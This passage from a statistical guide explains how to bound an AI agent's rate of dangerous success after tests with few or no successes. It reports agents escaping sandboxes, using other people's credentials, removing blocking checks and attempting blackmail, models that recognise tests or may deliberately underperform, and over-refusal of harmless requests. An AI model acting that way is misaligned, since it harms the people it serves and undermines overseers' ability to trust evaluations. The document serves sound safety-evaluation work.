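Brown and colleagues' case is reasonable for general scientific use. A safety threshold is different because the two kinds of error have different consequences, and the developer has promised a limit on the more dangerous one. If the plan states a risk of 5% and the actual risk is 6.7%, the developer has broken that promise, even if errors elsewhere bring average coverage back to 95%.

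The criticism that the exact bound is wasteful is also weak when a test allows no successes. By definition, an agent whose true rate equals the one-sided exact bound has exactly a 5% chance of showing no successes, so the extra coverage comes only from agents with lower rates. For example, 299 runs can never give a bound below 0.5%, so the bound is always correct for an agent with a true rate of 0.5%. No method could remove that extra coverage at zero successes without raising the risk of a false pass at the threshold.

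### Ten attempts at a network attack

Long agent tasks often allow only a few attempts, which makes the intervals very wide. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack that runs from exploring a corporate network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens.

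For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is 10.8% to 60.3%. The exact interval is wider, at 6.7% to 65.2%, and the Jeffreys interval is 9.3% to 60.6%. All three support the conclusion that the model can complete this attack and does so in anywhere from about a tenth to well over half of attempts. Once there are a few successes, the choice of method matters much less than the number of attempts.

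If a model had instead completed none of ten attempts, the Wilson interval would run from 0 to 27.8%. AISI also ran Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with the same budget, and Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, so the other two presumably scored 0 of 10. Either could still have a true success rate of 25%. The results don't even establish that Mythos Preview finishes more often than Opus 4.6. If the two had the same true rate and produced three successes between them, Mythos Preview would get all three 10.5% of the time.

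The number of steps completed gives more information than a count of finished attacks. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps, which is halfway through the attack, and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22. A result reported only as 0 of 10 finished attacks would not show that Opus 4.6 was getting that far.

Mythos Preview did not complete AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show weakness at attacking such systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version of the model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. An upper limit applies only to the version tested. The newer version's Wilson interval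 on "The Last Ones" is 31.3% to 83.2%, which overlaps the earlier version's interval, so the two counts alone are weak evidence of improvement on that attack. The "Cooling Tower" result is a clearer change, because no model had completed that simulation before.

### What AI researchers recommend

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, brought much of this statistical debate to AI evaluation. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies the Wald interval in large samples. It works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but developers increasingly rely on specialised tests with tens or hundreds. On a 20-question test of tool use, Bowyer and colleagues found that some models' CLT intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

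Bowyer and colleagues also simulated evaluations. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 100%, and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes, from 3 to 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the 95% CLT intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior did well at every size, and they recommend either over the exact interval, which they consider too wide.

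That advice suits ordinary benchmarks better than zero-success claims. When true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, only about one in a hundred is below 1%, so average coverage is a very poor guide to coverage at the rates that matter in the running example. The simulation also favours the Bayesian interval, because that interval's uniform prior is the distribution that generated the true rates, which guarantees correct coverage on average.

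Bowyer and colleagues give a few lines of code that calculate two-sided versions of the intervals with SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing. For 299 runs without a success, the upper limits are 1.27% for Wilson, 1.23% for the exact method and 1.22% for the Bayesian interval. A developer who planned 299 runs and then copied this code would find that none of the three intervals supports the claim.

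In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reaches a similar recommendation from a larger set of simulations, some of which use real benchmark results. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that chooses a method automatically and uses the Wilson interval for a single success rate measured on 15 to 100 items. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, because most versions were too narrow.

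The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not give an interval for AISI's ten attempts. A minimum is sensible for software that also compares models and corrects for biased judges, since those methods become unreliable in very small samples. The exact bound for a single rate is valid for any number of trials, although a bound of 25.9% for ten trials or 95% for one may be too high to be useful.

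Few evaluators have used the zero-success limit to plan a test. Metere (2026) did so in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, which evaluates Metere's own software for blocking dangerous messages from AI agents. One measure is how often the software blocks a harmless message, so a "success" here is a false alarm. Metere chose the number of harmless messages by calculating the Wilson upper limit for zero false alarms, and explained that the textbook interval would have zero width in that case.

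The paper gives this limit as about 0.036 for 100 messages, 0.000384 for 10,000 and 0.0000037 for a million. The Wilson formula gives 0.0370, 0.000384 and 0.00000384. The first and last of Metere's figures match the exact two-sided limit instead, so the paper appears to have used two methods and given both the same name. The differences are too small to affect its conclusions, but they could change the result of a test whose threshold fell between the two values. Anyone checking the figures also has to guess which method produced each one.

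A larger concern is that Metere's program generated the 10,000 messages from templates, so they may contain much less information than 10,000 independent messages would. None of the intervals in this section corrects for that.

### Which bound to use

The best choice depends on what the developer wants to do with the result:

- To claim that a rate is below a threshold, use the exact one-sided bound. It keeps the risk of a false pass at or below the stated level for any number of trials, and it also works if the plan allows some successes.
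- To describe a rate after at least one success, or to show several models on one chart, use the two-sided Wilson interval.
- If a regulator or a reporting template requires Wilson for a zero-success claim, use the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval and plan for 381 runs instead of 299. With seven or more trials, this limit keeps the risk of a false pass below 5%. The one-sided Wilson bound does not.
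- Use a Bayesian interval only with a prior that the developer has justified and recorded before the test. The Jeffreys interval also needs the exact upper limit in place of its own when there are no successes.
- Never use the Wald interval or the bootstrap for a count of zero.

In the running example, the plan could state that the developer will claim a rate below 1% only if the one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound is below 1%. The report can also give the Wilson interval for readers who expect one, as long as the plan makes clear that the claim depends only on the Clopper–Pearson bound.

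## What counts as one trial, and whether the test could have caught a success

The exact bound of 1% after 299 runs without a success depends on the runs being independent and the test recording every success. If either assumption is false, switching to a different interval doesn't help, because every method takes the count and n as given.

### Prompts, responses and campaigns

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reported that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts rather than responses. Kaur points out that the two units give different rates. The interval from 0.33% to 3.09% describes the share of prompts that draw a harmful response within five tries. Users receive single responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful. If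 each of the four prompts drew between one and five harmful responses, the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

The choice of unit matters even when nothing harmful appears. Zero in 328 prompts gives an upper bound of 0.91%, and zero in 1,640 responses would give 0.18% if the responses were independent. Five responses to one prompt are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will usually refuse it again.

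For the same reason, a conversation should count as one trial. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) recommends having another AI model play the user and react to each answer, and failing the tested model if any of its replies is inappropriate, Business Standard reports. People often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth, according to the passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. In Anthropic's example, a user slowly presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question may look harmless on its own.

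Suppose a tester runs 299 conversations of five replies each and sees nothing harmful. Counting each of the 1,495 replies as a trial would give an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of harmful replies, but that assumes the replies are independent, and replies in the same conversation are not. Counting each conversation as a trial gives an upper bound of 1% on the share of conversations that go wrong. The tester could instead send 1,495 unrelated single prompts. Those trials might well be independent, but they could not detect harm that appears only as a conversation escalates.

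The choice of unit matters most when an expert attacks the model and adapts each prompt to the last answer. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. One failed campaign gives an upper bound of 95% on the chance that such a campaign succeeds. Counting its hundred prompts as separate trials would give 3%, and Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the arithmetic in their own favour. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over.

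In the running example, a trial is one two-hour run. The developer's plan should require testers to restore the simulated network and clear any notes the agent kept before each run. It should also include a check for faults that affect many runs at once. If the network's outgoing connection was down for 150 of the 299 runs, none of those could have succeeded, and the other 149 give a weaker upper bound of 2.0% on the success rate.

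### Thirty templates with ten runs each

Testers often make many prompts from a few templates by changing details such as the company's name or the type of database. Suppose the developer writes 30 templates, runs each one ten times and sees no successes in 300 runs. If all the runs are independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 1.0%. If runs of the same template always give the same result, the test has only 30 independent trials, and the bound is 9.5%.

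Most tests fall somewhere in between. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how much more alike runs of the same template are than runs of different ones. It is 0 if they are no more alike and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per template, the usual correction is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

With ten runs per template and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 300 runs carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. With 25 runs per template and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4.

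The design effect is only an approximate correction because it describes how much clustering increases the variance of an observed rate, and the chance of seeing exactly zero depends on more than the variance. The exact bound also requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size is usually not a whole number. Kaur therefore recommends reporting the exact bound for the nominal count next to a bound from a model of the clustering, such as the beta-binomial.

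The beta-binomial model gives each template its own success rate and assumes that these rates follow a beta distribution with mean p. The chance that one template produces no successes in m runs is

[b / (a + b)] × [(b + 1) / (a + b + 1)] × … × [(b + m − 1) / (a + b + m − 1)]

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. Raising this to the power of 30 gives the chance that the whole test shows no successes, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For the 300 runs, the two corrections give:

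| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound from effective sample size | Upper bound from beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 9.5% | 9.5% |

The rougher method is more cautious here, but under both methods a correlation of 0.1 is enough to leave the claim of "fewer than 1 run in 100" unsupported.

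Kaur's reporting template asks for an estimate of ρ from the run, or an upper limit on it. ρ is hard to estimate after zero successes, because every run has the same result and the data can't show whether runs of the same template resemble each other. The developer could take ρ from an earlier test that did produce successes, perhaps on a model with weaker safeguards, but that value might not carry over. It is safer to assume that ρ is 1 and count templates instead of runs. The claim then needs 299 templates, with one run of each.

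### These tasks or all such tasks

The bounds of 1.0% and 9.5% can both be correct because they apply to different claims. If the developer claims only that the average success rate on those 30 templates is low, the templates are fixed and the only randomness is in how the agent behaves from run to run. As long as testers reset everything between runs, the 300 runs are independent, as the formula requires, and the 1.0% bound holds.

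If the claim covers database thefts of this kind in general, the templates are a sample, and a sample of 30 is small. A new template then adds more information than another run of an old one. The templates also have to be a fair sample of the tasks the claim covers, which the first 30 the team thought of probably aren't.

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much repeated answers to the same prompt vary. Four open models each answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, using five random seeds (the numbers that start the sampling) at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across the 20 answers.

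Even so, answers to the same prompt were much more alike than independent answers would be. Google's Gemma 3 12B refused 78.5% of the time overall, so five independent answers would all be refusals for only about 30% of prompts. In fact, its five answers all got the same label for 87% of prompts at the highest temperature and 95% at temperature 0. Repeating a prompt at temperature 0 therefore adds very little information. The models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Some of the variation came from the judging, where two judge models agreed on 89.1% of the answers both had labelled.

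Larsen recommends one answer per prompt at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and ten when pooling across temperatures. These sample sizes are meant to find the label a prompt usually gets, and they are too small to catch rare successes. One request for a copyrighted passage drew 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full answers. Its usual label is "refusal", and three random answers would include no full answer about 61% of the time.

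### A grader that misses successes

Suppose the grader notices only a share s of the successes, called its sensitivity. An agent with a true rate of p then produces recorded successes at a rate of s × p, and the number of runs that the test needs becomes

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − s × p0)

With a sensitivity of 80%, the developer needs 373 runs instead of 299. If the developer does only 299, the risk of a false pass rises from 5.0% to 9.1%. At 50% sensitivity, the developer needs 598 runs.

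A server log that records the arrival of a whole database should rarely miss a success. Tests that score text are more likely to miss one because they usually rely on another model as the judge. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

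If 78% were the true sensitivity, the developer would need 383 runs. But Zhang and colleagues compared self-assessment with another classifier, which also makes mistakes. If that classifier catches 90% of harmful conversations and self-assessment catches none of the other 10%, the real sensitivity is about 70%, and the developer needs 426 runs. The real sensitivity could also be higher than 78%, since self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

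A false-positive rate of 1% is also a problem when the threshold is 1%. An agent that never succeeds would trigger about three false alarms in 299 runs, and would have only a 5% chance of triggering none. People therefore have to check every flagged run, using a rule the developer wrote beforehand. This removes false alarms but does not find missed successes, which are all among the unflagged runs. If successes are rare, reading a sample of the unflagged runs will rarely find one.

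Planting known successes among the transcripts is a better way to measure how often the grader misses one. If the grader catches all of 59 planted successes, the 95% lower bound on its sensitivity is 95%, by the same calculation that puts an upper bound of 5% on the success rate after zero successes in 59 runs. The developer can then plan 314 runs. An agent at the threshold passes only if the grader catches every planted success and records none in the real runs. Whatever the grader's true sensitivity, at least one of these two events has at most a 5% chance, so the chance of a false pass is also at most 5%.

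This works only if the planted successes are as hard to spot as real ones. According to Business Standard's account of the recommendations, a judge may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning, and may favour longer answers or models from its own developer. A judge misled by warnings could score well on planted examples that carry none, then miss every success by an agent that always adds one. The plan should list the forms a success might take, include planted examples of each, and state how many misses would make the test invalid. Ryan reports that Anthropic also recommends checking AI judges against human experts.

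### Positive controls

Planted transcripts are one kind of positive control, a case that should produce a success if the test works. They check only the grader. An engineer can check the simulated network by copying the database by hand and seeing whether the server's log records the copy's arrival. To check the prompts and tools as well, the developer needs a reference model known to be able to do the task. If that model also scores zero, the test has failed, and the agent's zero is not evidence of safety.

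A harmless version of the task is useful too. The agent gets the same tools and has to copy a public file to an approved server. If it fails, the tools may be broken, or the agent may refuse anything that looks like moving data. Some models do refuse many harmless requests. *RefusalBench*, a project that tests models on biological research prompts, compares nine models that each refuse at least 95% of clearly dangerous requests and anywhere from 3% to 91% of harmless ones.

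A zero from a model at the high end of that range may be real, but it doesn't show that the model can tell a dangerous request from a safe one. Anthropic argues that refusal can itself be harmful. A model that declines every question about suicide would score well on a test of refusals but let down a person in crisis. Ryan reports that the company wants developers to measure both compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones.

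Kaur uses positive controls to work out how much a zero is worth. Let q1 be the chance that one trial of the procedure draws out harm from a dangerous model, and q0 the chance that it does so from an acceptable one. After n independent trials without a success, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

The further this is below 1, the stronger the evidence that the model is acceptable. Kaur's illustrative figures show why both rates matter:

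| Procedure | q1 | q0 | Trials | Likelihood ratio after zero successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 520 prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.77 |
| Campaign that separates the models well | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.11 |
| Campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 5 | 0.13 |
| Campaign that does not separate them | 90% | 90% | any number | 1 |

One failed campaign of a kind that discriminates between safe and dangerous models is better evidence than five failures of a kind that works on nearly every model. If a campaign works equally well on safe and dangerous models, its failure leaves the odds unchanged. At the rates in the first row, one failure of the discriminating kind is worth about as much as 4,400 benchmark prompts. A campaign that normally succeeds 90% of the time would fail five times in a row in one of every 100,000 tests, so a tester who sees this should suspect a fault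 in the test before believing either description of the model.

Red teams often publish attack success rates, which correspond to q1 alone. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them. Estimating q0 is harder because it requires a model that everyone accepts is safe. An upper limit on q0 is enough, since overstating q0 makes zero successes look like weaker evidence than they are.

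The reference model also has to resemble the one under test. In auditing games, researchers train a hidden flaw into a model and ask auditors to find it, which serves as a positive control for an audit. Redwood Research has published an argument that neither these games nor capability tests strongly support companies' claims that their alignment assessments are reliable. A flaw that arose by itself may be much harder to find than a planted one, because researchers know that the planted flaw is there and roughly what it looks like.

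The plan should specify the control, the number of control trials and the lowest control success rate at which the main result will count. If the control fails, the developer should fix the test and start again with new runs.

### Weak elicitation

Even with a perfect grader, a test can show zero successes because the testers did not elicit the model's full ability. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, went from 5% to 71% with better scaffolding. If the developer's agent succeeds in 0.1% of runs with the developer's tools and 5% with better ones, an upper bound of 1% would be correct for the developer's tools, but someone with the better tools would succeed in one attempt out of 20.

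Critics regard this as a common fault in developers' own reports. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that companies elicit too little from their models and so underestimate them, and that they publish too little for outsiders to judge how large the error is.

Developers sometimes acknowledge this problem. One of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 examined whether the model could time rare harmful actions strategically. According to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card (the developer's published account of its tests), Anthropic considered the model "under-elicited" enough to undermine confidence in the result, and had no other test to use. The commentary recommends assuming that future models have the ability. That seems right whenever the only evidence that a model lacks an ability is zero successes in a poorly elicited test.

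Searching harder for misbehaviour before the test is better than adding more runs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes auditor agents that are given considerable computing power for this search. They change the task or its environment, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. These audits have found models using other people's credentials and removing checks that blocked their progress. OpenAI then turns validated findings into fixed tests, which keeps the search separate from the measurement.

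The developer's plan should record how much time and computing went into the search for the strongest set-up, who carried it out and which tools they had. It should also state whether the safeguards were on, because a zero is evidence about what the agent can do if they were off, and about how the agent and its safeguards behave together if they were on.

### Models that recognise a test

An agent may also hold back because it has noticed that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of August, lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that the company considers it possible for a model to deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test, either because someone instructed it to or by its own choice.

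Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews transcripts of simulated conversations, and a judge scores each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) reports these figures in a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and complains that the company gives almost no estimate of how far recognition changes behaviour, or in which direction.

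It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate the danger. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests of those models would therefore overstate the danger. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models. To support a claim of zero successes, however, the developer also has to know whether the rate itself carries over to real use.

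Suppose an agent recognises the test in 40% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but acts as it would in real use in the rest. If recognition is independent of which runs would have succeeded, 299 clean runs give an upper bound of 1.7% on the success rate in real use, and the developer would need 498 runs to reach 1%. If the agent recognises every test, no number of runs is enough. A reference model that doesn't recognise tests will also distort the calculation for positive controls, by making the procedure look more sensitive than it is for a model that does.

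Nobody can yet measure whether a model recognizes a test well enough to apply such a correction with confidence. Testers can still plan to compare two versions of the task, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as many of those signs removed as possible. They can also state in the plan what share of runs can show signs of recognition before the developer will treat zero successes as inconclusive. Testers have to repeat the check for each new model because, as OpenAI warns, an environment that looked realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

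### From the test to real use

Even an agent that never notices a test may behave differently in real use, because it will get different requests. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This shows only that the tests differ from ordinary use. They may be much closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

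A change in conditions can also shift the rate a great deal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that in more than 1,700 scenarios built to tempt agents out of a sandbox, recent Claude models looked or reached outside it 21% to 32% of the time, but only about 2% or less when their instructions described the sandbox and its rules. Progress on one set of tests doesn't guarantee progress on others. Anthropic reports substantial improvement on its original tests of blackmail by AI agents, but a broader search of simulated settings still found concerning behaviour.

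Kaur's general argument is that a zero on inputs from the test distribution, Q, limits the average success rate over Q but does not by itself limit the average over the inputs in real use, P. For example, an agent might refuse every request in English and carry out every request in Portuguese. If the test is entirely in English, the agent will show no successes in 299 runs or in 299,000, but if half of the real requests are in Portuguese, its success rate in use is 50%.

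To extend the claim to real use, the developer needs a linking assumption, for example that no kind of input is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. The average success rate in use is then at most w times the rate in the test. If w is 5, a test bound of 1% becomes 5% for real use. To claim 1% in use, the developer would have to show a rate below 0.2% in the test, which takes 1,497 runs without a success. As w grows, the required rate soon becomes too low to test by counting. If the test leaves out some kind of input, as with Portuguese in the example, no value of w is large enough.

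Attackers make the assumption harder to defend because they choose their inputs. Once one attacker discovers that Portuguese works, others will switch to it, and the distribution in use moves toward whatever the agent handles worst. Kaur recommends reporting how consistently a model behaves when testers reword, translate or encode the same request, and how often it resists kinds of attack its developers had not prepared for. A test built from real conversations, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation, brings Q closer to P for ordinary users but helps less with attacks nobody has tried yet.

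Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends treating safety evaluations like any other experiment, by asking what was measured and which claims that supports. In the running example, the developer measured how often one version of the agent stole a database from one simulated network, using particular tools and a particular set of requests. The plan should describe where those requests came from, which kinds it left out, and how much real use can differ from the test before the claim no longer holds. Unless the developer can defend an assumption linking the test to real use, the claim should cover only the inputs tested.

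## Early stopping, repeated runs and several claims at once

Suppose the developer plans 299 runs with no successes allowed, and the agent steals the database on run 41. The developer can stop there or finish the other 258 runs without changing the 5% risk of a false pass. Adding runs to make up for the success, or patching the agent and starting again, raises that risk unless the plan allowed for it.

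### Stopping early

Stopping at the first success can't cause a false pass, because it only ends tests that the agent has already failed. It also saves a lot of runs. The test ends after an average of 95 runs for an agent with a true success rate of 1%, and after 33 for one with a rate of 3%. If the developer claims that the agent cannot do the task, one confirmed success refutes the claim and further runs add little.

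When the claim is about a rate, stopping at the first success loses some information. Refuting "fewer than 1 run in 100" takes seven successes in 299 runs, so a test that stops at the first success can only support the claim or leave it undecided. Stopping just after a success also biases the observed rate upward. For an agent with a true rate of 1%, the observed rate averages 4.6% across such tests.

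Statisticians are wary of looking at results during a test. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as favourable to the claim if the claim were false. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that anyone who keeps checking the p-value, and stops when it is low enough, is certain to find support for a false claim eventually.

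An unbroken record of zeros is an exception. If the true success rate is 1%, the exact 95% upper bound first drops below it after 299 runs without a success. The bound can therefore be wrong only if the first 299 runs all lack a success, which has a 5% chance however often the team checks the results. A team that runs out of money after 200 such runs can still report the exact bound for 200, which is 1.5%. This no longer holds after the first success, which gives the team a reason to change its plan.

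### Extending the test or starting again

If a team is willing to extend a failed test to 473 runs, the risk of a false pass is 7.6%, and it grows with each further extension the team would allow. If the team would also extend to 628 runs after a second success and to 773 after a third, the risk is 10.7%. With no limit on extensions, an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% will eventually pass. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the same mistake in road tests of driver-assistance systems, where each extension gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck.

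An extension does no harm if the developer plans it and makes the first stage stricter to compensate. For example, the agent could pass if it has no successes in 368 runs, or if it has exactly one and then none in 129 more runs. The total risk of a false pass is 5.0%. An agent with a true rate of 0.1% passes 92% of the time, as it would with the fixed plan of 473 runs, but the test takes about 400 runs on average.

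The developer can't make a failed test pass by accepting a higher risk of error afterwards either. One success in 299 runs would support the claim if the tolerated risk were 20% instead of 5%. Chugg, Lardy and colleagues explain in *On admissibility in post-hoc hypothesis testing* that a classical test is valid only if researchers fix this risk before any analysis, even when they have good reasons to change their minds about how serious an error would be.

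Restarting the test is worse than extending it, because each new attempt has its own 5% chance of a false pass. Five fresh attempts give an agent at the threshold a 23% chance of at least one pass, and fourteen give it more than an even chance. The attempts also take few runs if the team abandons each one at the first success. An agent with a true rate of 1% needs about 1,900 runs on average to produce 299 clean ones in a row, and a report of only those 299 would look like an honest test.

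Betschinske and colleagues write that a fixed test has to restart after too many failures in order to keep its error guarantee. That is correct for each attempt alone, but the guarantee does not cover the whole series of attempts.

### When the agent has really changed

If the team changes the agent between attempts, for example by training it to refuse the request, the new version needs its own full set of runs. Betschinske and colleagues point out that even small software changes can shift a system's behaviour considerably. The team should also use new variants of the task, since the change may fix only the variant that exposed the problem.

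Even with fresh runs, the developer gets repeated chances to pass. If the patches do nothing, testing five versions is the same as testing one version five times. Treating each version as a different agent with its own 5% error rate would be reasonable for one version chosen beforehand, but the developer will release whichever version passes first.

The plan should therefore divide the 5% risk among the versions. A developer who expects at most five versions can allow each a 1% risk, which takes 459 clean runs per version. If the number of versions is unknown, the developer can allow 2.5% for the first and halve the risk for each later version, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first three versions then need 368, 437 and 505 clean runs, and each later version needs about 69 more than the one before.

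### Wald's sequential test

A fixed plan makes no use of how the results are going. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945), does so after every trial while limiting both kinds of error. For the running example it works as follows:

1. Choose two rates to compare. Here they are the 1% threshold and a planning rate of 0.1%.
2. Choose the tolerated risk of a false pass, α = 5%, and the tolerated chance that an agent at the planning rate fails, β = 20%.
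3. After each run, calculate how much more probable the record is at 0.1% than at 1%. For k successes in n runs, this likelihood ratio is (0.001 / 0.01)^k × (0.999 / 0.99)^(n − k).
4. Pass the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − β) / α, which is 16. Fail it if the ratio drops to β / (1 − α), which is 0.21. Otherwise do another run.

Each clean run multiplies the ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by 10. Dividing ln 16 by ln(0.999 / 0.99) gives 306.4, so the agent passes after 307 clean runs in a row. Each success adds ln 10 / ln(0.999 / 0.99), or about 254, to the number of clean runs needed. The agent fails immediately if it succeeds in any of the first 83 runs. If its first success comes later, it can still pass with 561 clean runs in total.

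Here is how the test compares with two fixed plans:

| True rate | Passes 299 runs, none allowed | Passes 473 runs, one allowed | Passes the sequential test | Average length of the sequential test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 89% | about 330 runs |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 31% | about 270 runs |
| 1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% | about 140 runs |

For a safe agent, the sequential test is almost as likely as the 473-run plan to give a pass, and it takes about 30% fewer runs. A fail means only that the results fit a true rate of 1% better than a true rate of 0.1%. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% fails 69% of the time, so the developer should not report a fail as proof that the rate is above 1%.

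The false-pass risk is 5.5% because Wald's limits are approximate. Zhou and colleagues use a stricter limit of 1/α, which is 20 here. Reaching it takes 332 clean runs, and it keeps the risk at or below 5% even if the test has no lower limit and the team hasn't decided in advance when to give up.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply Wald's test to the claim that a model's success rate is below a stated threshold. They report that it needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The reduction is similar in the running example, where an agent that never succeeds passes after 307 runs instead of 473, or 35% fewer. But that is still eight more runs than the plan of 299 runs with no successes. For road tests, Betschinske and colleagues consider the freedom to stop or continue more valuable than any reduction in the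 shortest possible test.

Savings are larger when successes and failures are both common. *AgentAssay* (2026), a framework for detecting when an update has made an AI agent worse, compares success rates of 90% and 80%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 109, while the sequential test needs 52 on average if the agent is still at 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also examined published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports that a model lacked a capability were underpowered for the thresholds their policy claims implied. Sequential testing can't make an underpowered result adequate afterwards. It might have made an adequate test cheaper, but a developer with money for only 100 runs can't support a 1% threshold with or without it.

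To limit false passes, both rates that the test compares must be at or below the threshold. Betschinske and colleagues criticise a published proposal for driver-assistance systems because it compared the acceptable failure rate with a worse one. The equivalent here would be to compare 1% with 3%, treating 1% as good. An agent would then pass after 136 clean runs, and an agent with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass about 80% of the time or more.

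### When nobody has fixed the end

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each trial, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate. An ordinary 95% interval is only reliable at a single sample size fixed beforehand. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which applies the method to research on how neural networks work internally, gives the example of a team that checks its results after 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and decides each time whether to continue. With a confidence sequence, the team can stop at any of those points for any reason and the 95% guarantee still holds.

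The price of this freedom depends heavily on the formula. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives a simple construction that divides the 5% over all possible sample sizes. After n trials, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

√(ln(2 / δ_n) / 2n), where δ_n = 6 × 0.05 / (π² × n²)

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a tighter formula of the same family to decide whether a model breaks a rule more or less often than a set limit. Both rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which allows for as much random variation as a coin toss would produce. Their width shrinks with the square root of n, so they are very slow when the rate is close to zero:

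| Method, for a 5% risk of error | Clean runs needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| Fixed plan, no successes allowed | 299 |
| Likelihood ratio of 20, comparing 1% with 0.1% | 332 |
| Likelihood ratio of 20, averaged over all rates from 0 to 100% | 984 |
| Formula in *Chance-Constrained Inference* | about 32,300 |
| Simple formula in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* | about 139,000 |

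The averaged likelihood ratio is useful when the developer has no idea what planning rate to choose. If the developer can make a reasonable guess, the ordinary ratio needs far fewer runs. If the plan is only to "use a confidence sequence", the test could require anywhere from a few hundred runs to more than a hundred thousand.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, try to narrow the intervals faster by using earlier models' results to choose the next question. This method helps measure a model's ability on a fixed set of questions.

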